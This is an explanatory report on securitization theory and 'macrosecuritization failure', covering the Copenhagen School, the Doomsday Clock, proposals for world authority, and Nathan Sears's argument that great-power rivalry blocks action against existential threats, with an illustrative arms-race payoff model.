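# Macrosecuritization: treating threats to human survival as a security matter, and why it has usually failed

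## What securitization is, and how it was extended to humanity

Securitization theory, developed by international relations scholars, describes how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. According to the theory, someone with enough standing must present a danger as a threat to survival, and other people must accept that claim. Their acceptance makes room for measures that normal politics would forbid or delay. The size of the danger does not settle whether it becomes a security matter. Researchers have used the theory to study immigration, transnational crime, HIV/AIDS and terrorism. Macrosecuritization is the same process at a larger scale, where what needs defending is bigger than any one state and, at its largest, is the human species.

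The larger scale matters because a few dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change, threaten every country, while the states that would have to deal with them mostly focus on the threats they see in one another. The political scientist Nathan Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for states' recurrent failure to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival, in a dissertation whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Whether the historical record supports his claim depends a good deal on how one defines securitization and failure.

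### Security as something people do with words

The theory took shape in Copenhagen toward the end of the Cold War, and its authors, chiefly Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, soon became known as the Copenhagen School. Security specialists were then arguing over the scope of their subject. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* describes a split between "narrowers", who limited it to military and political stability between states, and "wideners", who wanted to include non-military threats to people. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that the wideners left no way to tell security problems from other problems. If security includes welfare, identity, development and freedom, it becomes another name for whatever is politically desirable. He proposed studying what people do when they use the word "security".

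Wæver borrowed from the philosophy of language the idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action instead of describing one. Saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising, and people place bets and name ships in the same way. Wæver argued that "security" also works like this. When a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, the speaker moves it into a separate area of policy and claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. The word has this force because it comes from a field in which states challenge each other's independence, with war as the model case. A state that loses such a contest loses the power to decide anything else, so the contest has to come first. Anyone who calls pollution or drugs a security problem claims the same priority for them.

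Security and insecurity are therefore not really opposites. Wæver points out that a secure country and an insecure one both have a security problem, and differ only in whether they have an answer to it. The alternative to both is for nobody to treat the matter as a security problem. Desecuritization brings this about by moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary political bargaining.

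Wæver's main example is European détente, the easing of tension between East and West in the 1970s and 1980s. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could treat almost any contact between their societies and the West as a threat to the survival of the system. Western advocates of détente, including Willy Brandt of West Germany, therefore began by stabilizing the existing order, to remove the excuse for repression, and then bargained over how much contact would count as normal. Wæver concedes that this was not what finally brought the regimes down, though he thinks it softened them. He reads the collapse of 1989 as a security speech act that failed. The ruling circles had lost confidence in their own account of the world, and when the crisis came nobody would issue the call to order. Declaring a security issue is always something of a gamble, because the speaker can lose authority if the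 declaration fails.

### The parts of a securitization, and one case from start to finish

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave the theory its fullest form in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which supplies most of the vocabulary. The **referent object** is the thing whose survival the speaker says is at stake. The **securitizing actor** is the person or body that declares the threat and has enough standing to be heard. **Extraordinary measures** are actions that the normal rules of politics would not allow or prioritize, and the **audience** is the people whose acceptance the actor needs to make those measures legitimate. Until the audience accepts, the declaration is only a **securitizing move**.

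The referent object does not have to be a state. E-IR lists five sectors in which securitization can occur (military, political, economic, societal and environmental). In the societal sector the referent object is a group's identity, while in the environmental sector it may be an ecosystem or an endangered species. "Functional actors", such as the media, academics, think tanks and non-governmental organizations, influence how people talk about a threat but cannot by themselves move an issue out of normal politics. Scientists who warn of a global catastrophe are usually functional actors.

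Any issue falls somewhere on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. A non-politicized issue has not reached public debate. A politicized issue is publicly debated, and ordinary institutions deal with it under ordinary rules. A securitized issue has moved into a kind of politics "beyond the established rules of the game", a phrase from the 1998 book quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). Desecuritization moves an issue back down the scale.

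The Copenhagen writers name three "facilitating conditions" that help a move succeed. Stritzel (2007) counts these, together with the speech act, the actor and the audience, as the foundations of the theory. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, lists them as the form of the act, the position of the speaker, and the historical resonance of the threat. An act has the right form when it presents a threat to survival, a point of no return after which nothing else will matter, and a way out. A head of government who warns of tanks at the border easily meets all three conditions, while a chemist who warns of an invisible gas may meet the first but will struggle with the others.

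The French response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, which E-IR analyzes, illustrates the whole sequence. Terrorism was already a politicized issue in France, handled by the police, the courts and parliamentary debate. After the attacks President François Hollande, a securitizing actor whose standing nobody could question, declared that "France is at war". The referent object was the nation and its way of life, since he said the attackers had struck France because it is a country of liberty. The threat was an army of jihadists. The point of no return was his claim that the Islamic State group threatened the whole world and had to be destroyed. The way out was immediate border controls and a state of emergency. In the following months France stepped up its air strikes in Syria, and the emergency gave the security forces domestic powers that were controversial at the time. E-IR calls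 this a successful securitization. Desecuritization would mean lifting the emergency and returning terrorism to the ordinary police and courts.

E-IR argues that "war" was a choice of description, and that this choice opened the way to a war policy. It makes clear that this does not deny that the attacks happened or that the Islamic State group was dangerous. E-IR also argues that leaders magnified the threat, since terrorists had killed more people in Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, but the theory does not depend on this claim. Someone can accept that threats become security issues through persuasion and also think that the persuaders have sometimes understated the danger. They may be more likely to understate than to exaggerate threats to the survival of the species.

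### Who has to agree, and how anyone could tell

The French example has a gap, because E-IR reports what Hollande said and what the government did, then infers from the government's actions that the audience accepted his argument. This is a standing weakness of the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a literature review, collects criticisms that the 1998 book makes securitization depend on the audience's acceptance but says very little about who accepts or how. The book requires only that the argument gain enough resonance to serve as a platform for emergency measures, without explaining how to measure resonance. Wæver himself has conceded that the term "audience" needs a better definition.

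One proposal, which the review takes from a study of human and drug trafficking in post-Soviet Central Asia, is to treat a change of policy as the sign that securitization has occurred. The review objects that policies change by degrees, so it is unclear how much change should count. A worse problem seems to be circularity, because if the measures are the evidence for acceptance, acceptance can no longer explain the measures.

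Other scholars have tried to divide the audience into parts. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of what makes a case convincing. Paul Roe separates moral support from formal support, such as a vote of the legislature, and applies the distinction to the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won Parliament's agreement, and the invasion went ahead. The review sensibly concludes that one should look for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers somebody to act, which in Roe's case was Parliament.

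Thierry Balzacq, one of the theory's most influential revisers, defines securitization as a set of practices by which an actor uses metaphors, images, emotions and policy tools to bring an audience to see its own vulnerability. He does not insist on a sharp line between normal and exceptional politics. In his account, a successful securitization produces a policy made to fit the threat, which may or may not suspend the usual rules. Dalponte (2021), in *COVID-19 y seguridad regional*, adopts this version and stresses that Balzacq often writes of a "polity" where others write of an audience. A polity contains rival voices, and it can redefine the threat and bargain over the remedy as well as accept or reject what it is told.

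McDonald doubts that speech alone turns an issue into a security matter. Television pictures of the burning World Trade Center probably did as much as any speech to shape American ideas of threat after September 2001, and bureaucratic routines can convey that a group is dangerous without anyone announcing it. He also objects to the theory's focus on a single moment of intervention, since a sense of threat may build up over years through many small steps. And a theory that considers only people with the standing to speak for a state will tend to miss everyone else. Lene Hansen made a related point about honor killings, where silence does more than words to keep women insecure.

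These criticisms have force, but they create a problem that McDonald acknowledges. Once images count as securitizing moves, it becomes hard to say who made the move or what it was for, because a photograph is ambiguous and the photographer is usually not asking for emergency powers. He still regards language as the most central means of communicating meaning. For judging historical cases, the practical consequences are fairly modest. Speeches and declarations are the natural place to start, but budgets, military plans and standing institutions are evidence too, and the absence of a famous speech does not prove that a government felt no alarm.

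### Above the state

In 1995 Wæver held the traditional view that security centres on the state. National security was an established practice with its own literature and tradition, but he thought "individual security" and "international security" were unclear phrases that got what meaning they had from the contrast with national security. He pictured the concept of security as an hourglass with the state at its narrow middle. On this view, what happens to individuals and in the world at large matters for security only through the state.

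In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) reopened the question of where securitization happens. The Copenhagen School had placed referent objects at three levels of world politics: individual people, collective political units (often but not always states), and the system, or the world as a whole. It had held that nearly all securitization would happen at the middle level, because collective units easily construct each other as threats, and because a speaker who appeals on behalf of individuals or the whole system has trouble finding an audience. Buzan and Wæver did not withdraw either reason, but they asked whether the school had neglected something of substance between the middle level and the system.

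They called it macrosecuritization. The essay *On 'Macrosecuritisation', The Pandemic, and The United Nations* (2021) quotes the definition, which begins like that of any other securitization, with an existential threat to a valued referent object and a call for exceptional measures. But the referent object is larger than a state or nation, and a macrosecuritization also seeks to "package together" middle-level securitizations into a higher and larger order. It takes hold only if governments begin to understand and rank their own, more local threats by reference to the larger one, which a worldwide danger may not lead them to do. E-IR's *Applying Securitization's Second Generation to COVID-19* also emphasizes the overarching context in which people interpret and prioritize threats.

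The resulting pattern is a "security constellation", a set of securitizations so interlocked that one cannot understand any of them alone. Buzan and Wæver trace the idea to the sociologist Norbert Elias's concept of figuration. The Cold War is the standard example. The United States and its NATO allies named the Soviet bloc as their chief threat, and the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact named the Western bloc as theirs. The two definitions reinforced each other and drew in countries that might otherwise have worried about something else.

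Such a pattern can reach down to individual households, as it did in the far north of Greenland. In *Greenland in Arctic Security*, Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad trace the Cold War down through the levels to the founding of the American air base at Thule. At the level of the state, the base meant that Denmark no longer had full sovereignty over the island. The forced relocation that came with it threatened the identity of the local Inughuit people and the livelihood of individual hunters' households. The referent object thus changed at each level, and a confrontation between two alliances became a question of whether particular families could go on hunting.

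Governments can also reshape a macrosecuritization from below. Dalponte describes how they took up the American-led War on Terror after 2001 and used it for their own purposes. In Colombia, President Álvaro Uribe tied it to the drug trade and to his country's long internal war with the FARC guerrillas, which had nothing to do with al-Qaeda or the September 11 attacks. Colombia became the largest Latin American recipient of United States military assistance under the War on Terror, receiving more than six billion dollars between 2000 and 2008. Other governments applied the label to ethnic, religious or political minorities. Dalponte concludes that American pressure and prestige had spread a rather superficial macrosecuritization over much of the world, and that local additions gave it depth. He also proposes a general rule that the more actors a securitization includes, the less they have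 in common. If he is right, this is a problem for anyone who hopes to include all of humanity.

Macrosecuritizations therefore differ in the scale of what they defend, which may be a civilization, an alliance's way of life, the society of states or the planet. Some organize a great many lesser conflicts, as the Cold War did, and others hardly any. Audiences may accept them widely and deeply, widely but thinly, or only in one region. Buzan and Wæver treat the dimensions they compare as matters of degree. They admit that nobody can strictly measure these dimensions, but hold that careful reasoning can still rank cases on them.

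### Four ways of claiming to speak for everyone

A speaker who wants to combine the fears of many nations needs a claim that applies beyond any one nation. Buzan and Wæver call such claims universalisms and distinguish four kinds, according to the summary of their article in *On 'Macrosecuritisation', The Pandemic, and The United Nations*.

An *inclusive universalism* is a political or religious belief about the best way for human beings to live, and it is open to everyone. Liberal democracy and Soviet communism are examples. An *exclusive universalism* is a belief that one group has superior rights and status over the rest of mankind, as in the racial doctrine of Nazi Germany. The difference affects which states can join together. In a note to their article, Buzan and Wæver observe that liberal democracies readily recognize each other as alike, while fascist states see each other as different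 because their creed centers on an ethnic nation. Communist states fall in between, since each tends to think itself the only true representative of the doctrine.

In an *existing-order universalism*, the threat is to the institutions of international society themselves, for instance when transnational armed groups undermine the sovereignty on which all states depend. The day after the September 2001 attacks, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1368, which called any act of international terrorism a threat to international peace and security. States with very different beliefs could endorse it because all had an interest in the order it defended.

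The last kind is *physical-threat universalism*, a claim about planetary-scale dangers to the physical fate of humankind. Nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemic disease are the usual examples. Only in this kind is the survival of the species the referent object. Hobson and Corry (2023) likewise observe in *Existential security* that only some macrosecuritizations even potentially take the planet or the whole of humanity as the thing to be defended.

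The two most successful macrosecuritizations in the literature, the Cold War and the War on Terror, belong to the other kinds. Each side in the Cold War defended a form of society that it thought valid for all human beings, and described the other side as a mortal danger to it. That referent object is larger than any state, and the conflict packaged other conflicts together, as it did at Thule. In the War on Terror, the referent object was partly the liberal way of life and partly the order of sovereign states, and other conflicts were again packaged together, as in Colombia. Both therefore meet the definition, but neither included a claim that humankind would perish unless governments acted against the named threat. People did fear that the Cold War would end in extinction, but that fear was about the contest between the blocs, and belonged to a competing account of where the danger lay.

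Both successes also had an enemy with intentions, who could be hated and fought. Two cases, both led by the United States, cannot show that a macrosecuritization needs an enemy, but they suggest why a physical threat might be harder to securitize. The COVID-19 pandemic points the same way. *On 'Macrosecuritisation', The Pandemic, and The United Nations* compares the 1.8 million deaths from the virus recorded by the end of 2020 with roughly 271,000 deaths from terrorism between 2000 and 2017. The Security Council's terrorism resolution came within a day and stated flatly that a threat existed. Its resolution on the pandemic came in July 2020, after some half a million deaths, and found only that the disease was "likely to endanger" peace and security. The wording of two resolutions is weak evidence of what governments believed, and Dalponte points out that most states in Latin America, and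 in the world, did manage to legitimate extraordinary measures against the virus at home. But they did so separately, with different measures and different ideas of what the threat was, and their many national securitizations never combined into a common one.

### Three tests of success

The pandemic shows that it is ambiguous to say a securitization "succeeded". The word could refer to what governments believed, what they did, or whether anybody was safer afterwards. The cases of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, climate change, smallpox, the ozone layer and artificial intelligence need a separate test for each of these. This three-part division is this report's own, not Buzan and Wæver's or Sears's.

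1. *Did the great powers accept the claim?* The evidence should come from what their governments said, signed and wrote into their own plans, as far as possible independently of the measures that followed, since otherwise the circle described above closes again. The test refers to the great powers because, for most of these dangers, they are the nearest thing to an enabling audience, a point on which Sears built his theory.

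2. *Did they take extraordinary measures?* These need not be military. Giving up a whole class of weapon or admitting foreign inspectors to a laboratory would be extraordinary for most governments. A conference that ends in a statement of concern would not.

3. *Did the danger fall?* This takes the inquiry outside Copenhagen theory, which studies how people come to agree that something is a threat and leaves open how threatening it is. Nobody can say whether humanity has become safer without a judgment of that second kind, however uncertain, about warheads, pathogens or temperatures.

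A macrosecuritization can succeed without making humanity safer. During the Cold War, the great powers accepted one and took extraordinary measures because of it, but those measures included the nuclear arsenals, which increased the danger to the species. A danger can also shrink for reasons unrelated to any securitizing move, and those who raised the alarm deserve no credit when it shrinks because a cheap substitute comes on the market or an expensive program runs out of money.

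## The view that humanity has no one to speak for it and no audience

The simplest explanation of why macrosecuritization fails is that securitization needs a speaker with authority and an audience able to consent, such as a national government that can declare an emergency and a public that can go along with it or refuse. Humanity as a whole has neither, so if this explanation is right, better warnings and wiser leaders would make little difference.

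Buzan and Wæver supply the starting point in a passage quoted by Rhys Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*. They note that people have tried to make all of humankind a referent object, first over nuclear annihilation and later over the environment, but that the system level "has rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale". Lewis-Jones puts part of the blame on the lack of any authority above states that could see such a securitization through. The full argument has four premises:

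1. Collective identities form mainly at the middle level of world politics, and they form against one another.
2. Humanity has no outside enemy, so it has nothing to form against.
3. No body has the authority to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf.
4. No world public exists that could grant or refuse consent.

If all four hold, a warning on behalf of humanity could be accurate and widely believed and still change nothing, because nobody could turn the belief into powers to act.

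### An identity without an enemy

The first premise has considerable support. Juha Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a study of how China's government talks about global dangers, observes that a nation's core fears grow out of its weaknesses and history. A Polish politician who warns of invasion can rely on listeners to remember earlier invasions, but humanity has no comparable memory of extinction for a speaker to draw on. Security policy also sustains national fears. Lewis-Jones quotes Olaf Corry's remark that "deterrence assumes a threatening Other who can be deterred". A state that relies on nuclear deterrence therefore has to keep describing someone as the enemy.

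Identities larger than the nation do exist. Daniel Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, traces a "one world" outlook that has spread over several centuries through religion, exploration and astronomy, and lately through images such as the global village and spaceship Earth. He thinks it is now powerful almost everywhere. But an outlook is weaker than a loyalty, and people who think of the planet as one place may still refuse to pay taxes to it or fight for it. The Cold War blocs did command loyalty, but each had the other to fear. The first premise therefore depends largely on the second.

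The second premise is literally true, since humanity has no known enemy outside itself. The dangers in question come from things that people build or burn, so anyone who looks for a culprit will find some part of humanity. Naming that part as the enemy divides the group that one is trying to unite.

Governments can win consent for extraordinary measures without an enemy, as they did at home against COVID-19. Physical scientists have also identified a danger common to rival populations, which partly takes the place of an enemy. Deudney describes how researchers, many of them funded by the military, found in the 1970s and 1980s that a large nuclear war would destroy much of the ozone layer and fill the upper atmosphere with soot, causing cold and darkness that would ruin harvests. An attacker could suffer terribly even if the victim never fired back.

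The virus led to national emergencies but no common one. One explanation is that each of those governments had the legal power to declare an emergency and a public to answer to. This suggests that the third and fourth premises matter more than the missing enemy.

### Who could declare the emergency

Vuori points to a legal difference between national and global emergencies. In most states, the law automatically gives officials new powers when a national emergency is declared. Hardly any law provides for a global emergency, so when an international body declares a climate emergency, it acknowledges the danger and stresses its gravity but gives officials no new powers. Vuori allows that the World Health Organization's pandemic declarations might eventually give officials new powers.

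The United Nations Secretary-General has the best claim to speak for everyone. The UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any threat to international peace before the Security Council, and governments listen. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* quotes António Guterres telling the COP27 climate conference in 2022 that "we are in the fight of our lives […] and we are losing". This was a clear securitizing move, but the Secretary-General has no army, cannot levy taxes, and can only ask governments for measures that a president could order.

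The Security Council has the opposite difficulty. It can bind every member state, so it comes closer than any other body to having the authority that is missing according to the third premise. But each of its five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can veto its decisions. The Council can declare terrorism an emergency within a day, although it could do the same for nuclear arsenals only if the states with the largest arsenals agreed.

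Single governments sometimes speak for humanity too. Lewis-Jones cites Mexico's part in the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Xi Jinping has made a "community of a shared future for humankind" one of the main slogans of Chinese foreign policy. Vuori is wary of such claims because he thinks a state that tries to securitize on behalf of the world is also seeking major-power status, and that other states know this. He adds that people who make global security claims often present them as though they had no author, which lends moral weight to what may be a local interest.

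Scientists can establish that a danger exists, which diplomats cannot, but they hold no office that lets them act on the finding. Mass movements also lack formal authority. Vuori notes that a movement's leader may win moral support by convincing thousands of people that an issue is a matter of survival, yet gain no formal support or new powers. Movements can still influence people who have that authority. Deudney credits the anti-nuclear protests of the early 1980s with helping to revive President Ronald Reagan's old dislike of nuclear weapons, and so with some influence on the arms treaties that followed.

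The third premise is mostly right, though it needs rewording. Humanity has many spokesmen, but none has both the standing to speak for everyone and the power to act without the consent of the states that create the danger.

### The Doomsday Clock, a warning addressed to everyone

The best-known attempt to speak for the whole species is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists from the wartime bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, and the magazine introduced the Clock two years later. Its Science and Security Board sets the Clock every year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

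The Clock closely fits the Copenhagen School's idea of a securitizing move. The referent object is humanity and the planet, midnight is the point of no return, and there is a way out because the hands can move back. They started at seven minutes to midnight, according to World Politics Review's *Apocalypse Now*, and stood at two minutes in 1953, when the United States was pursuing the hydrogen bomb. In 1991, after Washington and Moscow had signed a treaty to cut their long-range arsenals, the Bulletin moved the hands back to seventeen minutes. By 2018 they were at two minutes again, and in January 2026 they reached 85 seconds, the closest yet.

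Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, treats these resets as a long series of securitizing and desecuritizing moves with a global referent object. He finds that the scientists' written statements appeal to reason, while the picture of the Clock appeals to feelings. He concludes that an image can help or hinder a securitization, but that it is hard to see how an image alone could bring one about where no institution has already accepted the issue as a security matter. No such institution existed at the global level, so the Clock would have had to securitize the threat by itself, which an image probably cannot do.

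The Bulletin has also had to decide whom to address. In its 2017 statement, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017), it first called on "wise public officials" to guide humanity away from the brink, and said that if they failed, "wise citizens must step forward and lead the way". The officials have power but answer to national voters and rulers, while the citizens are spread across some two hundred countries and have no common parliament or ballot through which to lead.

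Readers of such a warning judge the speaker according to their own politics. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) dismissed the latest reset as "a political performance" in aid of a progressive agenda. As an opinion piece, it is evidence only of how part of the American public responds to the Bulletin, but that response is what matters here. A speaker who claims to represent everybody invites listeners to ask whom he really represents. The sociologist Bertrand Vidal raises a different doubt in *Doomsday Clock*, arguing that the scientists borrowed the pattern of the biblical Apocalypse instead of reporting the threat objectively, which would weaken their only credential.

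The Bulletin has meanwhile widened the Clock's list of dangers to include climate change and other threats. DT Next's *Mobilising fear*, which holds that the Clock has outlived its usefulness, contrasts this with the Clock's original, purely nuclear meaning. The change has a drawback, because a government can accept or refuse a demand to get rid of nuclear weapons, but it is much less clear what it would be accepting if it agreed that the time was 85 seconds to midnight.

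Still, humanity has some audience. People in most countries have heard the warning, but they cannot grant powers to anyone.

The theory also does not require a world public. Vuori lists the audiences that matter for a macrosecuritization as allied governments, the great powers, whoever is accused of being the threat, and the speaker's own public. For nuclear weapons, the enabling audience is the handful of governments that own them, and accepting the claim would require them to give up part of their sovereignty. Vuori searched Chinese leaders' speeches, doctrine and diplomacy for the argument that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity, and found that China does not base its case on that argument, even though it opposes the weapons and calls for their abolition. There was an audience in Beijing, but it had its own reasons for supporting disarmament.

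### A world authority, and the fear of it

If the problem is that no one can speak for humanity, the obvious remedy is to create an actor that can. Deudney recounts that between 1945 and about 1960, almost everyone who thought nuclear weapons required a new world order believed it had to be a world state, though they disagreed about what kind. James Burnham wanted the United States to use its early nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government. A committee in Chicago drafted a constitution for a full liberal democratic federation. More modest federalists wanted a world state whose only function would be to own all the nuclear weapons.

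van Munster and Sylvest (2014), in *Reclaiming nuclear politics?*, study four writers of the 1950s and early 1960s whom they call "nuclear realists": Günther Anders, John Herz, Lewis Mumford and Bertrand Russell. None of the four used the label. They shared the conviction that modern liberal society would destroy itself unless it rethought its foundations, and that projecting insecurity onto a foreign enemy could no longer make anyone safe. Anders wrote that where once all men were mortal, now "Mankind as a whole is exterminable". The four put great stress on imagination, because they thought people had to be able to picture a common fate before they could build a politics beyond the nation. In effect they were trying to supply the identity that the first premise says is missing.

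The idea has modern defenders. Lewis-Jones suggests that a supranational body, probably the Security Council, might take control of the world's thermonuclear weapons. He draws on Campbell Craig, an international relations scholar who has written on the case for a world state, and on Craig's argument with Jan Ruzicka that non-proliferation and gradual disarmament are reformist answers to a revolutionary problem. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) reach a similar conclusion by considering how states think about time. They argue that a world of separate nuclear states cannot last, because governments that come to believe history could end will be driven to accept a hierarchy above themselves, while governments that keep assuming an indefinite future will underrate the danger and make nuclear war more likely.

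The standard objection is that a body strong enough to disarm every state could also oppress everyone, with nobody left outside it to help. Deudney says that all the early advocates saw this. They proposed many checks and balances but found none that seemed reliable, and reached what he calls a conceptual impasse. Lewis-Jones concedes that mistakes made at the global level would do global harm. I find no answer to this objection in the case for a world state itself.

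Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the period, thought a world state was necessary but impossible until people felt a world identity comparable to nationalism. The first premise therefore also counts against world government as a remedy, because if humanity cannot form the shared identity that a common emergency requires, it can hardly form one that would support a world government.

Instead of a world state, Deudney proposes a union in which no one, including the union itself, may hold deployed nuclear weapons. Members would dismantle their arsenals and keep only a guarded, mutually inspected capacity to rebuild them, so anyone who decided to use a bomb would have to wait a long time to have one. More than one authority would have to approve such a decision, and members could withdraw. He starts from the bomb's raw material because there is so little of it. All the world's weapons-usable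 uranium and plutonium would roughly fill a high school gymnasium. The design addresses the fear of despotism better than a world state does. But because members could withdraw and rebuild, they could still race to rearm in a crisis, and the nuclear powers would have to agree to the plan first.

### Why a few governments might be enough

The main reply comes from Nathan Sears, who accepted that no world body can speak and act for humanity but concluded that the great powers collectively decide the matter in its absence. In a paper summarized in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he asked which states have the material capacity to destroy humankind through nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence, and counted three: China, Russia and the United States. Three governments are few enough to negotiate directly, and if they agreed, they could do much of what advocates want from a world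 state.

States have sometimes agreed to limit nuclear weapons without a world government. Deudney lists bans on nuclear tests and on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, as well as deep cuts in the two largest arsenals. Humanity lacked a common authority both when states signed these treaties and when they abandoned them, so that lack alone cannot explain why states cooperated at some times and not at others.

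A defender of the structural view can answer that the structure affects how the great powers think. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) examine atomic control in the 1940s and climate policy from 1987 to 1992. They find that policy makers in a world of states tend to "eternalize" threats to humanity, which seems to mean treating them as permanent conditions with no deadline. That is plausible, but a tendency allows exceptions, which depend on how the strongest states regard each other. Even Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, sees repairing relations between the great powers as the main remedy.

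## The view that great-power rivalry defeats it

In his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Nathan Sears asked why states do not find the will and the resources to deal with threats to humankind. He argued that their response depends on whether the great powers agree that the common danger comes first, and that they often fail to agree because they fear one another more. Sears defended the dissertation in October 2022, as Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) record in a memorial editorial, and hoped to turn it into a book, but he died the following March.

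Sears counts only China, Russia and the United States as great powers because he asks only whether a state's own capabilities could destroy humanity. Most scholars would look at a country's armies, wealth or influence. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons but do not meet his definition. The definition already implies part of the theory. If the danger comes from what three governments possess, it follows almost automatically that nobody can remove it without them. The definition does not explain why those governments sometimes agree to remove the danger but more often do not.

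### What counts as a failure

Under Sears's definition, macrosecuritization fails when states do not respond to a speaker's warning in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger and ensure the security of humankind". The speaker must have a reasonable claim to be heard on the subject, present it as an existential threat to humanity, and offer hope of survival through extraordinary action. An ignored warning therefore does not count as a failure if the speaker lacks such a claim or says that nothing can be done.

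The last part of the definition is a problem because it includes the bad outcome. "Failure" already means that the danger remains, so the claim that putting the nation first is dangerous because it leads to macrosecuritization failure is partly true by definition. A defender of Sears can reply that the rest is a real claim about history, that putting the nation first stopped governments from doing enough. That claim could be false. To test it without the circularity that also arises with an audience's acceptance, a historian needs evidence other than the policy itself, such as internal memoranda and rejected advice.

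The definition also counts very different histories as the same failure. It applies both to a government that dismissed the warning and to one that fully believed it and halved its arsenal, but kept enough warheads to end civilization. Telling them apart requires the separate tests of belief, action and result.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the weapon

According to Sears, each great power faces two competing accounts of the danger. In national securitization, the nation must be protected from a rival state, so the remedy is to be at least as strong as the rival. In humanity securitization, humankind must be protected from the technology or process itself, so the remedy is mutual restraint, usually with some limit on what sovereign states may do.

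If a rival tests a new weapon, a general might say their country must have a better one within two years. A scientist might say both countries are now closer to a war that neither would survive, and that both should stop. They agree about the test, but a government would find it very hard to follow both of them. The general wants secrecy and speed, while the scientist wants inspectors in both countries' laboratories, including the laboratory the general is trying to hide.

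Sears claimed only that where the humanity narrative prevails, it can give the great powers room to agree. Persuading one government is not enough, because if it holds back alone, it is exposed to rivals that have not been persuaded. The great powers have to reach a consensus, and Sears named three conditions that influence whether they do.

One factor is how stable the distribution of power is among the great powers. If none of them expects to overtake another soon, giving up a weapon leaves them all in roughly the same position. If power is shifting, a rising state may suspect that an agreement to give up the weapon is meant to keep it in second place, and a declining one may see the weapon as its last chance to stay ahead. Both will then find the national narrative easier to believe.

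Sears also examined the power and interests of the domestic securitizing actors who try to persuade each state's officials and legislators. These actors can include chiefs of staff, ministers, weapons designers and independent scientists, but they do not have equal access. Those whose budgets depend on the rivalry tend to have access already. Scientists who want restraint usually have to ask for a meeting, and those who worked on the weapon may have lost their access by then.

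Leaders' beliefs about threats matter most when their advisers disagree. A president who sees an atomic bomb as just a larger bomb will listen to different advisers from one who believes it puts an end to war between great states.

These conditions can reinforce one another. For example, a new technology appears while power is shifting, the military warns that the rival will get it first, and the leader agrees. The government classifies the research and speeds it up. The rival notices, which gives its own hawks better evidence. By the time someone proposes joint control, each side has reason to suspect a trick. Sears studied the theory in detail in three cases: the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

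### An illustration with invented numbers

A government can be quite worried about a common danger and still decide to add to it. An example, which is purely illustrative and not taken from Sears, makes the reason easier to see. Two rival states must each decide whether to develop a dangerous technology or hold back. A catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000. A state that holds back while its rival goes ahead is left behind, which costs it 100, and a state that races alone gains 30. If both race, neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is zero if nobody races, 5 percent if one state does and 10 percent if both do. The expected results for either state are:

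| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −150 |
| State races | −20 | −100 |

The −20 is a gain of 30 minus an expected loss of 50 from catastrophe (5 percent of 1,000). The −150 combines a loss of 100 from being left behind with the same expected loss of 50.

Both states do best if both hold back. But if a state expects its rival to race, it does better to race too, since −100 is less bad than −150. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player's best choice depends on how sure it is of the other. Let *p* be the probability a government assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back has an expected result of −150(1 − *p*), while racing has −20*p* − 100(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if 20*p* is greater than 50(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 50/70, or about 71 percent. If each government thinks the other is 60 percent likely to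 hold back, both will race and end up at −100, when both could have had 0.

If the hawks convince their government that being left behind would mean a loss of 200, the threshold rises to 150/170, or about 88 percent, and restraint makes sense only if the government trusts its rival a great deal. If the scientists instead convince the government that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 2,000, the threshold falls to almost zero. Holding back while the rival races then means a loss of 200, the same as racing, so even the slightest confidence in the rival is enough to justify restraint.

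In these terms, national securitization makes leaders see being left behind as worse, while humanity securitization makes them see catastrophe as worse. Shifting power does harm because it makes being left behind look worse and the rival's promises harder to believe.

Leaders' beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is matter as much as their beliefs about how bad it would be. Suppose a leader thinks scientists' estimates of the risk are double the true figure, and so puts it at 2.5 percent if one state races and 5 percent if two do. Racing alone then yields a gain of 5. If the rival races, racing leads to a loss of 50 and holding back to a loss of 125. This leader should race whatever the rival does, and no treaty or reassurance would change that unless it also changed the payoffs. A summary of a recent article that builds on Sears, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*,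 suggests that something like this happened with the atomic bomb. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded that it needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. If so, part of what looks like rivalry was disagreement about the threat.

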